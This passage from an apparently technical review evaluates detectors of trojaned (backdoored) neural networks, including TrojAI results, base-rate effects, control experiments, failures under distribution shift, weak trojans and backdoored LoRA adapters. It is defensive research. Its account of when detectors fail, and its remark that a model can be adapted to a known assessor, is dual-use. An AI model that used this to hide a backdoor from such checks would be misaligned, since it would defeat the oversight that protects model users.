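Unlike cross-entropy, the AUC doesn't penalize poorly calibrated probabilities. A detector that gives every trojaned model 0.51 and every clean one 0.50 has a perfect AUC, but its probabilities are useless without a suitable cut-off. When Reese and colleagues selected detectors for a later analysis, they required a cross-entropy below 0.5 and, by default, an AUC of at least 0.85. It generally makes sense to report both scores, because recalibrating on a few labelled examples can often correct a detector's probabilities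 but can't fix poor separation between models.

### When trojans are rare

About half the TrojAI models have trojans, which is efficient for testing but probably far from the share in a public repository. As a hypothetical example, take a detector that is right about 95% of trojaned models and 95% of clean ones, and apply it to 100,000 models:

| | Half have trojans | One in 1,000 has a trojan |
|---|---|---|
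| Trojaned models | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 47,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 1.9% |

The detector distinguishes trojaned models from clean ones equally well in both cases, so its AUC doesn't change. But when trojans are rare, even a small error rate on the many clean models produces far more false alarms than correct ones. The detector's probabilities are also no longer calibrated. A probability of 95% that was accurate when half the models had trojans should now be about 2%.

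The detector could still be useful for screening, because it reduces the number of models to inspect from 100,000 to 5,090 and misses five of the 100 trojans. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of inspection. An operator who removed every flagged model without checking would mostly remove clean ones.

For half the alarms to be correct at this base rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 clean models. Showing that it meets this standard would require testing roughly 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. The largest TrojAI test set had 504 models, of which about 250 were clean. A detector with no false alarms on 250 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

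### Control experiments

A good score on independent test models doesn't show what the assessor learned. Every study should compare its assessor with a simple formula, because a formula doesn't need a population of labelled networks. If the formula does as well as the assessor, as robust accuracy nearly did on the digit networks, training an assessor is hard to justify. To make the comparison fair, the study should also use the training networks to choose the formula's cut-off.

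The study should also include an assessor that receives only the training settings, to show how much of the score comes from recognising how a network was trained. This assessor should receive all the settings together. In the study by Unterthiner and colleagues, the full set predicted accuracy well, but the learning rate alone predicted it with an R² of at most 0.035, and the other individual settings did similarly poorly. Testing one setting at a time would have wrongly ruled out this explanation. In trojan detection, the same control would show whether the trojaned networks had, for example, trained for longer than the clean ones.

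Another control is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, including any feature selection. Shuffling breaks the link between networks and labels, so accuracy on a balanced population should fall to around 50%. If it stays well above that over many shuffles, information about the test labels is leaking into training. This can happen when a builder uses all the models to pick the most informative of several million weights before splitting the models into training and test sets.

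However, shuffling the labels one network at a time won't detect leakage between siblings, because it gives siblings different labels. To test for this leakage, the builder should shuffle the labels by family, so that all networks with the same settings receive the same random label. The labels then have nothing to do with the property, and an assessor can beat chance only by matching a test network to its relatives.

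## What happens on models unlike the training population

Most of the scores so far come from models made the same way as the assessor's training models. A user's models usually come from outside that population, and an assessor can do much worse on them. Researchers have studied this population shift most closely in trojan detection.

Reese and colleagues separate two faults. A detector is over-fitted if it has memorised its training models, and over-specialised if it works on the kind of model it was built for but not on others. If E is the detector's average error, its error on another kind of model is the sum of three parts:

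E(other kind) = E(training models) + [E(new models, same kind) − E(training models)] + [E(other kind) − E(new models, same kind)]

The first bracket measures over-fitting and the second measures over-specialization. Suppose the average cross-entropy is 0.10 on the training models, 0.25 on new models of the same kind, and 0.80 on models of another kind. Over-fitting then adds 0.15 and over-specialization adds 0.55. An ordinary test on held-out models would measure only the 0.15 increase.

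### Detectors tried on other rounds

To measure over-specialization, Reese and colleagues took the detectors submitted to TrojAI image rounds 2, 3 and 4 (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran them on models from the other two rounds. They couldn't include rounds with other kinds of model, because a detector built for image classifiers can't process a language model, for example. The table shows how two successful teams' detectors did on the other rounds.

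| Entries built for | Purdue–Rutgers team | SRI International team |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Some success on round 3, poor on round 4 | Some success on rounds 3 and 4 |
| Round 3 | Several entries good on round 2, none good on round 4 | A little better on rounds 2 and 4 than a third team, which did poorly |
| Round 4 | Some entries good on round 2 and fair on round 3 | Poor on rounds 2 and 3 |

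Some entries had also over-fitted to the public models, though the holdout models gave no sign of over-fitting to the leaderboard.

The Purdue–Rutgers team's later entries worked on a wider range of models, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But NIST had already released labelled models from the earlier rounds, so the team could have trained on them. No entry in the table did well on a round later than its own, and users need a detector that works on models made after it was built. The comparison may be slightly too harsh because it used cross-entropy, which penalises poor calibration.

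Transferring techniques to another type of task was harder still. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked on images often failed on language and took the teams a lot of work to adapt. Sometimes the problem was simply outdated software, as when the evaluators tried earlier detectors on the September 2022 image round and found they could not load the newer models because a software library had changed.

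### A failure on round 13

Huster and colleagues' linear weight classifier had an AUC of at least 0.89 on five TrojAI rounds. On round 13, where the training and test models had different distributions and triggers, its AUC fell to 0.52. Seven versions of the method, with and without steps such as sorting the weights, all scored between 0.51 and 0.56.

The main version's cross-entropy was 1.14, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. It therefore gave high probabilities to many wrong answers, and a user looking only at those probabilities would have had no warning that the answers were wrong.

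The most likely reason the classifier did poorly on round 13 is that the test models differed from the training models. The task doesn't explain the result, since the models in round 10 also find objects in pictures and the classifier did well there. Nor does the small number of labelled models, since round 15 also supplied only about 40 per design and the classifier did well there too. The detector based on weight statistics reached 0.75 on round 13, so the weights still contained some useful information.

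### Training on one trigger and testing on another

Huster and colleagues got a much better result in a controlled experiment with the small Fashion-MNIST networks they had also used to test sorting. Some of the trojaned networks had a checkerboard trigger, which changes a few parts of a picture strongly, and the others had a watermark, which changes the whole picture faintly. The researchers trained the classifier on networks with one trigger and half of the clean networks, then tested it on networks with the other trigger and the remaining clean ones.

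| Network design | Trigger in training | Trigger in test | AUC, sorted weights | AUC, unsorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.99 | 0.47 |

With sorted weights, the classifier could detect networks containing triggers that were absent from its training data. Its failure with unsorted weights is little evidence about the effect of new triggers, because it also did poorly when the triggers were the same as in training.

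This shift was mild because the two groups shared their image data and network designs, and both triggers worked almost every time. The results for the fully connected networks also show that success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other. Xu and colleagues' ten-query detector did similarly well with new triggers on image classifiers. Overall, the evidence suggests that assessors can often handle a new trigger alone but have more trouble when other things change too.

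### Less reliable trojans

The trojans in official TrojAI models work reliably, but trojans made by other people may not. Reese and colleagues therefore reran detectors on models that NIST had trained but rejected partly because their trojans were too weak.

The first test used the question-answering round of August 2023. To qualify, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75 out of 1 for producing the planted answer when the trigger was present. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. Even so, the median fall in AUC across all entries was less than 0.05. Entries with a high AUC on the official models did not lose noticeably more than the others.

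The second test used the language-model round of April 2024. Reese and colleagues found 12 models in which every trigger fell short of the round's 95% requirement, and ran each team's best entry on them. Four entries had perfect official scores, but their results on these weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance.

With only 12 trojaned models and 12 clean ones, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12. A fall from 1.0 to 0.5 is unlikely to be due to chance, even for the worst of four detectors, but the sample is too small to establish how the other three compare.

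The two rounds also differ in too many ways to show why one fall was so much larger. The models in the second round were much bigger, and the teams had only 12 labelled examples to learn from instead of 120. Weak trojans may also be harder to find regardless of what a detector was trained on. For instance, a detector that searches for the trigger has less evidence to use when the trigger often fails.

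### A new base model

Assessors of fine-tuned language models face another kind of shift when the base model changes. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two detectors for trojaned adapters, one based on a model's answers to a set of test prompts and the other on the adapter's weights. The answer-based detector worked across base models of different sizes and families without retuning, but the weight-based one had to be recalibrated for each base model. This makes sense because a weight's meaning depends on the rest of the model, while answers to the same prompts can be compared across models.

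Testing an assessor on several base models doesn't necessarily show that it transfers between them. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The test adapters have different random seeds from the calibration adapters, but the same two types of attack and the same range of poisoning rates. A good score would therefore show only that the detector works on new adapters made by the same recipe.

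### Settings that predict mistakes

Reese and colleagues also looked for model settings associated with a detector's mistakes. For each good detector in a round, they fitted a decision tree that predicted from a model's settings whether the detector would classify that model correctly. They used Shapley values to see which settings most affected the tree's predictions. The table gives some of the differences they found in detector accuracy.

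| Round | Setting | Detectors right | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, finding objects | Fewer than 4 epochs of training | 94% | 75% with 4 or more |
| 13, finding objects | Fewer than 51 epochs | 82% | 76% with 51 or more |
| 9, language tasks | Fewer than 26 epochs | 84% | 97% with 26 or more |
| 11, classifying images | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% with more |
| 13, finding objects | Fewer than 6 classes | 73% | 83% with 6 or more |

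Because of these differences, a change in the mix of models can lower overall accuracy even if the detector is as accurate as before on each kind. In round 10, the detectors were right about 83% of the time overall. If all the models had trained for at least four epochs, and nothing else had changed, the figure would have been 75%.

The direction of an effect is less reliable. Detectors made more mistakes on models that had been trained longer in rounds 10 and 13, but fewer in round 9. The round 9 figure is based on 75 verdicts from 25 detectors, so probably on just three models. Detectors also had more trouble with less accurate trojaned models in round 4, but with more accurate models in round 11.

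The published margins of error are also too narrow. For round 10, they were calculated as if about 10,000 verdicts were independent, but these verdicts came from running 70 detectors on the same 144 models. Reese and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the rounds cover very few of the possible combinations of settings. In round 4, the settings they studied allow about 900 million combinations, and they had about 300 models.

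Across the rounds, they conclude that training settings often matter, that networks with few classes tend to be harder to judge, and that the choice among well-known designs and datasets often makes little difference to the detectors. The detectors had usually seen those designs in training, so the last finding is limited evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar ones. There were also exceptions, such as one team's detectors in round 11, which correctly judged 95% of the ResNet-50 networks but only 67% of the MobileNets.

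### Possible causes

One possible cause is a shortcut, a difference between the two groups of training models that has nothing to do with the property. Suppose 90% of the trojaned networks in a population trained for longer than usual, and only 10% of the clean ones did. An assessor that detects long training will be right 90% of the time. If both groups in the next population train equally long, it will be right half the time, but its confidence will not drop. Asefaw and colleagues point out that traces of the training data in a network's weights compete with the effects of training settings, random noise and the order of the units, so an assessor could learn many other patterns instead.

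A shortcut would explain the confident mistakes on round 13, but nobody has identified one there. The success with new triggers on Fashion-MNIST doesn't rule out shortcuts, because if the trojaned networks were all trained differently from the clean ones in some way, that difference would carry over from one trigger to the other. The clearest evidence that shortcuts matter is still the large drop in accuracy that Suri and Evans found when they added stricter controls.

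Another possible cause is that the training population has too little variety, so the assessor learns a real sign of a trojan that is specific to that population's designs, triggers or training methods. This fits the image rounds, where the Purdue–Rutgers team's entries covered more kinds of models as more became available. It also fits round 13. The Fashion-MNIST result shows that the training population doesn't have to include every trigger, but it doesn't show how much new models can differ from that population in other ways.

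The third possible explanation is that large networks have spare capacity, which can hide a trojan. This could have contributed to the failures on language models with weak trojans, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same detectors were perfect on the official models from the same round. The trigger experiment doesn't support it either. Huster and colleagues describe their convolutional networks as having more capacity than the fully connected ones, yet the classifier's average AUC was higher on the convolutional networks. Both designs are tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about large models.

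Lack of variety in the training set is probably the main cause, but the experiments weren't designed to separate the causes. For round 13, a useful test would be to add a few labelled models from the new distribution to the training set, then a few with the new triggers, and see which addition restored the score. The experiments also covered only accidental differences, but someone who knows which assessor will check a model may adapt the model to it.

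### The size and mix of a model zoo

Adding nearly identical networks to a zoo won't help much if the zoo lacks variety. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticises an earlier ResNet-18 zoo whose training runs differ only in random seed. Predicting a property in such a zoo largely means predicting random noise. The paper introduces four new zoos, including two with deliberately varied training settings and one of trojaned ResNet-18 networks.

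Varied settings don't guarantee that the networks behave differently, however. In their study of phase transitions, Schürholt and colleagues propose checking for five conditions: underfitted, too small for the data, both, overfitted, and well trained. They identify these from the training error, the shape of the error around the trained weights, and how similar separately trained networks are. They expect assessors trained on all five conditions to be more robust in practice. This is plausible, but their pilot experiment tested assessors only on networks from the same zoo as the training networks.

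A varied model zoo can still differ from the models people use. Falk and colleagues say they optimised their vision transformers for diversity rather than performance. An assessor trained on many mediocre networks may learn to recognise the worst ones, but a user needs to compare good ones.

Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025) report the most detailed experiment on the composition of a model zoo in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*. They trained the weight-embedding method SANE on ResNet-18 networks from one or more zoos, used it to generate new networks, and measured how accurately these classified images without further training. Generating networks is a different task from predicting a network's properties, so the results are only indirect evidence about assessors.

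| Networks used to train SANE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | EuroSAT (satellite pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trained on CIFAR-10 | 30.2% | 14.9% | 8.5% | 18.9% | 43.9% |
| 100 trained on CIFAR-100 | 18.5% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Both sets together | 62.5% | 32.0% | 27.2% | 53.9% | 72.1% |

Mixing the zoos more than doubled the average accuracy, and it helped even on the last three datasets, which were new to SANE. Part of the gain came from having 200 networks instead of 100. Among zoos of equal size, the mixed one still did better, but by less. The method also used some information about the new datasets, since it started from five example networks trained on each one.

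The researchers then varied the number of networks from 50 to 300. Adding networks stopped helping sooner when the zoo contained only one kind than when it was mixed. But small mixed zoos did worse, apparently because they had too few examples for the harder datasets. Horwitz and colleagues' assessor also got worse when they added networks from other model trees. More variety therefore seems to help only if there are enough examples of each kind and the method can compare them.

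Public repositories could supply that variety without anyone having to train a zoo. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) trains an encoder on models from Hugging Face that vary in design and training data and have little documentation. The resulting summaries often work better than those learned from laboratory zoos, and they also transfer to models for types of data absent from training. Such an encoder could give an assessor more widely applicable summaries, but a builder who wants to detect trojans would still need models labeled as containing them.
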